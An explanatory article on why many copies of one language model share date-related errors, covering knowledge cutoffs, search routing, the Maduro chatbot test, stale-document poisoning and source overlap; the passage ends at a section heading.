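# Keeping many copies of a language model from making the same date-related mistake

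## Why copies of one model are out of date together

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, which sets billions of internal numbers called weights. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The weights reflect later events only if the developers train the model further. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. A conversation gives the model more text to work from, but only for that session.

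There is always a gap between the cutoff and the day people start using the model, and it keeps growing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a cutoff of January 2026 for that model, a release on June 9, 2026, and retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027. So the model was more than four months behind on its first day, and it will be more than sixteen months behind on the earliest day it can retire. Anthropic warns users about this in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page with a cutoff for each model. (A single date is a simplification, since one model can have several partial cutoffs that differ from the stated one, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025).)

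A *copy*, or instance, is one running session of a model, and a *fleet* is all the copies in use at a given time. A single job can use many copies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes the model coordinating more than a thousand subagents, which are helper sessions that each handle part of a task. All copies of a model run on the same weights, so their training data ends on the same date. They differ only in the text each one receives and in the random draws that pick among likely next words, which add no information about recent events. Human clerks read different newspapers, so some hear about a new rule before others do, but no copy learned in training about a rule made after the training data ends.

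Developers and operators have five main remedies. They can let the model search the web, write today's date into its instructions, update it more often, state where its knowledge ends, or train it to be suitably unsure about the present. Each remedy affects every copy at once, so it can also introduce a new mistake that all the copies share.

### Old facts and changing dates

The remedies address two problems. One is *staleness*, which means being wrong because the world changed after the developers gathered the training data. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) described facts that change as having an expiration date. In their example, Alaska's capital will probably be the same in twenty years, but its governor almost certainly will not.

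For example, on July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and Bình Dương province became part of Ho Chi Minh City. A model asked which province an old Bình Dương address is in should now answer Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models on thousands of questions like this. Seven small models had no knowledge of the reform. When both the ward and its province had changed, 88–95% of their answers used the old divisions.

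Newer training data did not always correct the answer. Of the 67 models that Phan and Nguyen probed, at least 20 usually gave the new province when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Strictly speaking, this falls outside the definition because the change had reached the training data, but the person with the parcel still gets the same wrong province. Phan and Nguyen suspect that older text about the old map outweighs the newer text, though they did not measure this.

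Most of what models get wrong is not due to outdated knowledge. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law at stated dates, and separated outdated answers from other wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.7% of 880 questions right. Only 6.5% of its answers were outdated, while 46.4% were wrong in some other way, mostly with values that appear nowhere in the rule's recorded history. The link between outdated answers and the cutoff was also uncertain. In a second run with eight models, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's cutoff. That gap shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval that included zero, when Nicolaysen counted only the most recent differing value as outdated.

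*Date sensitivity* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the date it is told or infers. For example, a pupil might submit the same arithmetic problem on Tuesday and Wednesday and get a right answer on one day and a wrong answer on the other. The problem has nothing to do with time, but the software around the model adds the current date to a hidden block of instructions.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with the dates of 2024 and found that changing only the date in the instructions affected the accuracy of all nine. Between a model's best and worst dates, accuracy differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 points on school mathematics. These are extremes from a whole year of dates; the averages across models were about 2.5 and 7.8 points. No date was reliably good, as a given date moved two models' scores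 in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

The average score also hides most of the changes in individual answers. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tracked individual questions across six models and four benchmarks. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong, and two randomly chosen dates from 2024–2026 switched 6.6%. Overall accuracy moved by only about 2.3 points between such dates, because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. An operator who monitors the average would therefore see little sign that a user could get a different answer to the same question the next day.

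On any given day, every copy in a fleet normally receives the same date, so the date is also a shared cause. (In these experiments the models always chose the most likely next word. With random sampling, the date would shift the odds of an answer instead of flipping it, but the shift would be the same for every copy.) A model that isn't given the date still has a built-in sense of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that this year is close to the model's training cutoff.

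### How correlation changes the number of errors

Suppose N copies answer a question and each is wrong with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two copies' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and one if the copies always fail together. A *correlated error* is one that many copies make together because of a shared cause.

The variance of the number of wrong copies has two parts. Each copy contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and there are N of those. Each ordered pair of different copies contributes a covariance, r·p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) of those. Adding them gives

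Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If N = 10,000 and p = 0.02, the expected number of wrong copies is 200 whatever r is, but the spread around 200 depends on r.

| Correlation r | Mean number wrong | Standard deviation | Chance a second copy is wrong, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 141 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 990 | 51% |
| 1 | 200 | 1,400 | 100% |

With independent errors, the number of wrong copies nearly always falls between about 170 and 230, and an operator can plan for that. A standard deviation of 990 around a mean of 200 implies a lopsided distribution, since the count can't go below zero. For example, these figures would result if no copy were wrong on about 96% of questions, and each copy had a 51% chance of being wrong on the other 4%, so that roughly 5,100 failed at once. The long-run average is the same as with independent errors.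 Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to spot in a small test, makes the spread ten times wider than it would be with independent errors.

Copies of one model make separate random draws, but their errors are correlated across questions because the copies share the same chance, q, of getting a particular question wrong. On any one question, the copies' draws are independent, but q varies widely between questions. It is near zero for the capital of Alaska and can be near one for a province that no longer exists. Across questions, r equals the variance of q divided by p(1 − p). The more cleanly questions divide into ones that every copy gets right and ones that every copy gets wrong, the closer r comes to one.

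The value 0.5 is an illustration, but a repeat test by Phan and Nguyen suggests it is plausible. They asked four models the same 80 address questions three times each. Two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Muse-Glimmer, gave the same kind of answer all three times on 80–100% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was right about half the time when asked plainly, did so on only 56%. Three independent coin flips would all match 25% of the time. In general, the expected share of questions with three matching answers is 1 − 3p(1 − p)(1 − r), and solving for r with Sonnet's figures gives about 0.4 or a little more. This is a rough estimate from one model and 80 questions of a single type.

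It also assumes that every copy faces the same question. Users of a real fleet ask about different things, so the correlation across a day's traffic should be much lower. The correlation rises when many sessions depend on one changed fact, such as a new tax rate, or when hundreds of subagents start from the same false premise.

### Comparing copies

Asking several copies the same question and comparing their answers works well when their errors are independent. If each copy is wrong 2% of the time, a second copy has a 98% chance of being right when the first is wrong, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. But with errors correlated at r = 0.5, the second copy is also wrong 51% of the time when the first is wrong.

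The error passes unnoticed only if the two copies also give the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often that happens. Two Qwen3 models answered 1,171 problems eight times each with written-out reasoning on, and again with it off, using identical weights. Reasoning made matching errors more likely in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics set, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models err less often, which roughly offset the harm to voting overall, but a majority vote still confirms an error when the wrong answers match.

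Those were mathematics and science problems, and there is reason to expect copies to share errors more often when the problem is an outdated fact. A miscalculation can produce many different wrong answers, but when a fact has changed, every copy has learned the same outdated answer, such as the old province or last year's rate.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, which they named the self-consistent error: a model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 repeated samples. A standard detector that looks for disagreement among samples scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 or better on errors that varied. Some of that failure follows from the definition, since a detector of disagreement can't find any where there is none. The more worrying result is that self-consistent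 errors did not become rarer as models grew larger, while the varying kind did. (Different models shared few of these errors in Tan and colleagues' tests, which is a reason to compare across models rather than across copies.)

The evidence on outdated facts comes from *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which tested six small open models on questions about office holders, company owners and football coaches. One model with a 2022 cutoff named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the right answer was Luis Enrique. Comparing ten sampled answers per question scored 0.54 at spotting facts that had changed since training, barely better than chance. The models were somewhat less confident on average when they gave outdated answers, but they gave 31% of those answers with more confidence than the median correct answer. A detector that Elbadry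 and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.83–0.95, so that activity contained a usable signal that comparing answers mostly missed.

### Four questions for any remedy

The obvious thing to ask of a remedy is whether it lowers the error rate, p. Most published tests measure something close to this.

A remedy can lower the error rate while raising the correlation, r. Suppose one halves the error rate of 10,000 copies from 2% to 1% by making them all rely on one source, which raises r from 0.1 to 0.9. The expected number of wrong copies falls from 200 to 100, but the standard deviation rises from about 440 to about 940. That trade is probably worthwhile for a service that answers unrelated trivia questions, but it might not be for one that files thousands of tax forms overnight.

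For the reasons above, agreement among copies is weak evidence that the remedy has worked. Detecting a failure therefore requires a source the copies don't share, such as a dated official record, a different model, or a person who has heard the news.

The last question is whether the operator can undo a failure quickly. One advantage of a shared cause is that a single correction can reach every copy. An operator can replace a wrong line in the standing instructions for all new sessions at once, but an error in the weights lasts until the developers change them or work around it. Neither correction fixes parcels already shipped with the old province on the label.

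## How a model decides whether to search

The most direct remedy for staleness is *search grounding*, fetching documents when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. Most chatbots can do this, but they don't search for every question. The automatic decision about whether a question needs a search is called *search routing*.

When a question arrives with the operator's standing instructions, the system estimates whether the knowledge stored in the model's weights is enough to answer it. If not, the model writes a query, reads the results and answers from them. Otherwise it answers from memory. The estimate is the weak point because it usually depends on the same weights that may be out of date. If a model's training data ended before an election, nothing in its memory marks the old office holder's name as possibly wrong.

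In a simple early design, Google gave each question a score between 0 and 1, which was higher when a search was more likely to help. The system searched if the score reached a threshold, which was 0.3 by default. Developers could set it to zero to search every time. In Google's examples, a request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13 and a question about the latest Formula 1 winner scored 0.97. A request to suggest a toy for a two-year-old scored 0.36, enough to trigger a search by default, although Google commented that the model didn't need one. According to Google Cloud's *ground with google search*, only the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 models supported this scoring.

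In many current products, the model chooses whether to search by writing either a request to a search tool or an answer. Its standing instructions have a limited influence on that choice. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models one another's search instructions and sent each model the same 1,000 prompts. With its own instructions, which told it to err on the side of searching too much, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts. With GPT-5.3's instructions, it searched on 478. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. Rewriting the instructions can therefore change how often copies of a model search, but most of the difference between these models came from the models themselves.

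### Why not search every time

Searches cost money. OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per thousand searches when Kale (2025) compared them in *Look It Up*, or about one cent per question. That is negligible for a single user, but a service that searched once for each of 100 million daily questions would pay about a million dollars a day. Searching also makes the user wait, and the model has to process the text that comes back. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) combined these costs into one measure, counting each search as 500 generated tokens (the word pieces that models produce). Across nine models, search doubled the average cost per correct response, from 382 to 765.

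Search can also make answers worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people, places and other entities, once from memory and once with a required search. With search, 154 of the 350 descriptions that had factual problems without it improved, but 48 of the 150 that were already good got worse.

So there is a real case for routing, if the model can tell which questions need a search. Wu and colleagues found that models often can't. GPT-5.5 chose to search on 32% of the same task, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight. Yet it scored 0.85, exactly what it scored with no search at all, while the best choices would have given 0.94. It had searched about the right number of times, but often on the wrong questions. (The 0.94 is somewhat flattering, because it takes the better of two runs for every question and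 some of the difference between runs is luck.)

A router that searches only when the model's confidence is low would miss many of the confident but outdated answers that Elbadry and colleagues found.

### The Maduro test

On Saturday, January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the technology magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results at length. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those, and added Perplexity, a search product marketed as giving real-time answers.

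ChatGPT replied that there had been no invasion or capture, that Maduro was still in power, and that the confusion probably came from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Claude balked at first and then searched, and Gemini answered with sources.

The wrong answers did not last long. Readers on Slashdot reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all gave up-to-date answers to the same question that afternoon. On January 5 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research group at Columbia University, sent Wired's question to ChatGPT again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly.

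In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the Tow Center attributes a wrong answer that ChatGPT gave Wired to inconsistent decisions about when to search. The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. If the cutoff had been the cause, the answer should have stayed wrong, but it was correct within two days, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time.

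It's a good argument that old weights aren't the whole explanation, but it leaves other possibilities open. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, suspected that OpenAI had patched this particular problem by hand within a couple of hours. ChatGPT's search tool may also have been slow to pick up the news. In an earlier test, the Reuters Institute's *ChatGPT is now online* found that ChatGPT had no details of a school bus crash until two and a half hours after the BBC's first alert, but had a political announcement within five minutes. Gemini's answer shows that sources were online when Wired asked, but not that ChatGPT's tool would have found them.

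The evidence for a routing fault is stronger for Perplexity because it came from the company. A spokesperson told Wired that Perplexity had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it, which could produce an answer from stale data. Whether a question looks fraudulent has little to do with whether it needs fresh facts, so relying on the fraud flag led to the wrong routing.

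None of these tests shows what share of a model's copies were wrong at once. Wired reported only one reply from each product, so we can't tell whether every copy of ChatGPT would have denied the capture at 9 a.m. or just some.

Commentators also disagree about what to call the failure. Wired described the wrong answers as expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. Marcus took a similar view of the cause, arguing that language models on their own are inevitably stuck at the time of their training. CJR called the failure a product defect. Companies advertise search as the feature that keeps answers current, and users can't see or control the signals that decide whether it runs.

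CJR has the stronger argument, since people were using a product with a search tool, and another product got the question right that morning. But any router that sometimes skips a search will sometimes skip one that was needed, so what the model writes in those cases matters a great deal. If ChatGPT had replied that its information ended in September 2024 and that it hadn't searched, users would have known to look elsewhere. Instead it told people who had read the news correctly that they had fallen for misinformation.

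### How often models search when they should

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how models in five commercial products chose between searching, answering from memory and selecting "not enough information". They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles dated November 17–18, 2025, which they believed was after the models' training cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on about 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others.

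The wording of the question mattered a lot. Just over half of the news questions contained a hint about time, such as a year or the word "recent".

| Product | Searched, all news questions | With a time hint | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions where it searched. On the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times. The results for the remaining two products are unusable because the test software could not reliably detect their searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also discovered afterwards that GPT-5 mini, unlike the others, had not been told to search only for current or obscure facts. That omission makes the comparison between products less reliable, but it doesn't explain the gap between hinted and unhinted questions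 within each product.

In August 2026, Kale tested four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. The questions used cues such as "currently" to point to the present, but the models still didn't always search. Search rates ranged from 87.5% for GPT-5-mini to 93.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of the answers given without a search was right.

Models from different companies differ widely in how often they search. On the 1,000 prompts that Amani and colleagues took from real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.3 searched on 140, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 584, Grok 4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The averages they report imply that all four searched on about 129 of the same prompts, so the other three covered nearly all of GPT-5.3's 140. A model that searches often is therefore a plausible check on one that searches less.

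More searching did not always mean better answers. When GPT-5.3 searched, an automated judge rated the factual accuracy of its answers at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 for the same prompts with search off. Claude's rating fell slightly with search, from 3.41 to 3.29. These ratings are weak evidence because, in a check of 30 answers, the judge came within one point of the typical human rating only 67% of the time.

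### When every copy skips the same search

If each copy in a fleet runs 92% of the searches it needs, it may skip the other 8% at random, in which case most copies would still search on any given question. It's also possible that every copy skips the search on the same 8% of questions.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan asked each question only once, so their data can't fully separate the two cases. But the effect of time hints gives a rough minimum for the correlation. GPT-5 mini skipped the search on about 2% of questions with a time hint and 18% of those without. Dividing the variance in skip rate between those two groups by p(1 − p), where p is the overall skip rate of 8.5%, gives a correlation of about 0.08. If 10,000 copies faced the same question, the number skipping the search would average 850 across questions, with a standard deviation of about 800 instead of the 28 expected from independent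 misses. The real correlation is probably higher, since questions differ in more ways than whether they contain a year.

Surprising events are probably among the worst cases for deciding whether to search. Wired's question, as Slashdot reports it, had no date and no word like "latest", and its premise was that something extraordinary had happened. To a model with a 2024 cutoff, that premise looks much like a false one, so a search seems pointless.

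Developers have good reasons to discourage searches on questions that really do have false premises. Xie and colleagues tested models on such questions, including how many eggs tigers lay, where the model should point out the mistake. With search on, the share that models handled correctly fell from 69.6% to 60.7%. But the test also treated a question about the winner of the 2030 World Cup as unanswerable, which is correct now but won't be in 2031. Training a model to stop searching on questions like these could easily make it worse at handling the next case like Maduro's. All the copies would learn the same habit and treat the same true event as implausible.

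This is an inference, since none of these studies compared surprising events with routine ones, but at least one other case fits it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the standing instructions for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president. Without that line the model would deny it, because its training data ended too early and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, a claim that resembled the new fact.

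Operators can correct a routing rule faster than they can correct a model's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic put a section called "search_first" at the top of the behaviour instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, according to elvec1o's *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*. Such a change reaches every new session in Claude's web and mobile apps but, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, not the copies that other companies run through Anthropic's programming interface, so those companies have to write their own rule.

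Developers can also make the system search every time for questions about, say, office holders, prices or laws, rather than letting the model decide. Kale tried a version of this, running a Google search for each of the 288 questions and giving the model a summary of the top two results. GPT-5 got 91% right, compared with 71% when it ran its own searches. Skipped searches can explain at most 8 points of that 20-point gap, because GPT-5 had already searched on 92% of the questions. The rest must come from what the two systems searched for, what they found and how the model used it.

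## What happens when the search results are themselves outdated

A model that searches the web can still give an outdated answer if the search returns an old page. In 2025 journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot whether they should worry about bird flu, and it replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) reports that the source was a BBC article from 2006. The question was part of a study in which 22 public broadcasters checked news answers from four AI assistants. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, though that figure covers many faults besides old pages.

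The problem has continued. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

When a search runs, the software around the model copies passages from the pages it finds into the prompt, next to the operator's instructions and the user's question. The model then predicts an answer from all of that text. If the weights favour one answer and a passage supports another, the model may give either. Nothing checks whether the passage is still true unless a developer adds that step.

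Search is meant to correct a model whose weights are out of date, so the model should follow the page when the page is current. Search does harm when the model learned about a change in training but follows a page written before that change. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) named and measured this problem in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. "Poisoning" usually implies an attacker, but these documents were genuine and had once been right.

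### How often an outdated document wins

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, cases in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Each reversal came with a question, the old and current answers, and a document supporting each answer. The documents were short, usually just a year and a recommendation, so the test is simpler than a real search that returns several long pages.

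An answer counts as poisoned if the model is right with no document but no longer gives the current answer after receiving the outdated one. The poisoning rate is therefore

Poisoning rate = (right without a document, wrong with the outdated one) / (right without a document)

Questions that the model gets wrong anyway don't count, so the rate measures only harm that the document does.

Twelve models answered the medical questions without a document. Nearly all were close to perfect on reversals from long ago, but their accuracy on recent ones ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Even the weakest model therefore got most of the recent questions right on its own, and an outdated document could turn those correct answers into wrong ones.

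The main comparison of prompts used medical questions and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (8 and 7 billion weights). Including the outdated document in the prompt changed 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's from right to wrong. Adding an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge raised those rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

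It's a little unfair to blame a model for obeying that instruction. An operator might reasonably write it because the weights are old and the search results are supposed to be new. With current documents and the same instruction, six open models each got at least 86 of the 87 medical questions right, and they corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without the documents. The same line in the standing instructions therefore affects every copy, helping when the page is current and hurting when it isn't. The 30% and 37% are a better guide to the effect of an old page on its own.

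With the instruction in place, the results varied a lot by subject:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 83 medical questions correctly by itself but got 74 of them wrong when given a single outdated document. In smaller tests on the other three subjects, the same happened with 16 of 79 questions. GPT-5.5 probably received the follow instruction too, so its results are best compared with those in the table.

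These percentages are shares of questions, not shares of copies. As in the date experiments, the models always chose the most likely next word, so every copy with the same prompt should give the same answer. A 30% poisoning rate therefore means roughly that, on 30% of the questions, every copy that reads the page goes wrong. Giving the same page to a different model is also a weak check, at least in medicine, where all four models in the table lost most of their correct answers.

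Asking the model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Even where it had recognised the old advice as superseded, it failed 35 of 53 questions when a prompt told it to follow the document. Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered "uncertain" about the outdated recommendations but still usually followed them.

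### The same document on two dates

Outdated and current documents recommend different things, so comparing a model's answers with each can't show whether it pays attention to time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals in which the old advice had a clear end date, and for each one showed every model the same outdated document twice. One prompt set the question at a date when the advice still applied, and the other set it after the advice had ended. The prompts were otherwise identical, and the model chose between the old answer and the current one.

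The test was repeated in three formats. One gave only the dates, another added a sentence stating when the advice stopped applying, and a third put that information in a small table. The score is the share of old answers at the earlier date minus the share at the later date. A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
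|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched on 6 of the 50 questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 7. With an expiry stated in the table format, both models switched on all 50. With the sentence format, Qwen2.5-72B switched on all 50 and Llama-3.1-70B on 47. The small models improved much less.

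Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can have the dates and still not use them properly. But part of the problem may be that the models lacked the necessary information.

 A date doesn't reveal that anything has changed. The model has to know about the change from training, and Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff is December 2023. But missing knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. With no document, the two large models gave the current answer to 70% and 74% of the recent medical questions, far above the 12–14% of cases in which they switched here. (The two sets of questions differ, so this is a rough comparison.)

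A stated expiry makes the task much easier, because the model only has to compare two dates. Ahmed and colleagues found support for this inside the large models. When they swapped the internal activity at the question's date between the "before" and "after" prompts, the preference for the old or current answer shifted accordingly. Swapping the activity at the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the same components helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers.

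A US legal doctrine shows how the conditions differ. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Suppose a user asks in December 2026 whether a court must still defer in this way. (The answers here are illustrations, not recorded outputs.)

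Without a document, a model that learned about the 2024 decision in training should say that courts no longer defer to reasonable agency readings of the law, because judges now decide what the law means for themselves. The software then adds a line of documentation from 2015 saying that courts do defer. That was accurate in 2015, and the line contains no sign that the law later changed. A model misled by it says that courts still defer, and someone preparing a court case could rely on a doctrine that no longer exists.

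Finally, the software keeps the 2015 line and adds that the rule applied until June 28, 2024. December 2026 is after that date, so the model should again answer no. The same document and expiry date would correctly lead to yes if the user had asked what courts did in 2010, which is one reason not to delete every old page.

A web page from 2015 won't show that its advice expired in 2024 unless someone adds the date later, perhaps the publisher, an official register or the operator. A wrong expiry date would probably mislead the large models about as reliably as a right one helps them, and it would reach every copy that used the record.

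### Ranking newer documents higher

A search system can also try to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. It took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and scored each one:

Score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how closely the document's meaning matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the document contains explicit language about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

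Suppose a collection covers 2005 to 2025. A document from 2015 has a similarity of 0.80, one from 2024 has 0.70, and neither mentions supersession. On similarity alone, the older document ranks first. With the re-ranker, the older document scores 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the newer one scores 0.35 + 0.475 = 0.825, so the newer one ranks first. But if somebody has swapped the date labels, the older document scores 0.875 and the newer one 0.60.

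In the test, each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the re-ranker lowered the rate of bad answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two subjects:

| Subject | Model | Ranked by similarity | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

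Three of the four improvements were statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still bad. Old documents can't explain all the bad answers. Qwen2.5-7B got only 55 of the 100 law questions right unaided, so the 64% must include some it would have got wrong anyway.

When the documents had no dates, the changes ranged from a 4-point improvement to a slight decline, and none was significant. When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker never chose the current document, so it did worse than ranking by similarity alone. A publisher could cause this by accident, for example by moving an old website and giving every page the date of the move. Every copy that used the re-ranker would then favour the same outdated pages.

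Even a correct date can mislead if a new page repeats outdated information. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text. The detector classified about 16% of the pages they could read as AI-generated. They didn't measure whether those pages were outdated, but a model with a 2024 cutoff could write a page today that describes the world as it was in 2024. A re-ranker that favors recent pages would rank that page higher because of its date.

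### Whether copies read the same pages

In current products, copies that search for the same thing do not all receive the same top results. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 80 questions to ChatGPT 20 times each, using two versions of the model. They compared the pages from each pair of runs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pages in both lists by the number in at least one. The index averaged about 0.30, which means that for two lists of equal length, about 46% of the pages in one also appear in the other. When they compared websites instead of pages, the index was about 0.40.

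Other measurements are similar. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found average overlaps of 0.32 to 0.43 between the sources for identical queries within a day. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), the overlap between cited websites was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Longer research tasks can vary much more. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) reports that when a commercial research agent ran the same prompt ten times, the median overlap between two runs' citations was just over 0.01.

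This variation should make errors from a single bad page less correlated across copies than if every copy read the same list. Some correlation remains because some pages appear in many of the searches. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 8–9% of the pages found for a question appeared in at least 14 of the 20 runs. An outdated page in that group would reach about 70% or more of the copies that asked the question. Pages that recurred more often were also more likely to be cited.

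Different pages can also contain the same mistake. Thousands of pages written before June 2024 describe *Chevron* as good law, so two copies could read entirely different pages and still give the same wrong answer. None of these overlap studies checked whether the pages agreed on the facts, so they don't show how correlated the resulting errors would be. The research agent's results give a small hint, because its runs overlapped more in the organisations and other entities they mentioned (a median of 0.12) than in the pages they cited.

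Citations are also concentrated on certain websites, though the degree varies by product and subject. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed over 366,000 citations from 12 models, only 9% of which were to news. Twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. For Google and Perplexity, the top twenty received 31.9% and 28.5%. Allaham and Diakopoulos, who covered politics, health and the environment, found that 25 websites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59% of the websites appeared only once. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that a single website received 28.6% of citations in the Chinese Doubao app.

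Relying heavily on Reuters is probably better than relying on random blogs, because its reporting is usually right and it publishes corrections. But it also means a mistake by Reuters would spread further before the correction arrived.

Differences in sources are another reason to check an answer with another company's product rather than with another copy. Yang compared the mix of news outlets that models cited, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models from the same company scored 0.82–0.99, and models from different companies scored 0.11–0.58. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, found a similar pattern in the answers themselves, using 60,000 responses to questions that call for a list. Two runs of one product named a different first item 32% of the time, and changing the product usually changed the list more than rerunning it did. Asked for three folk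 sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it. (They measured agreement, not accuracy, so the more stable answer isn't necessarily the better one.)

### Shared suppliers and outages

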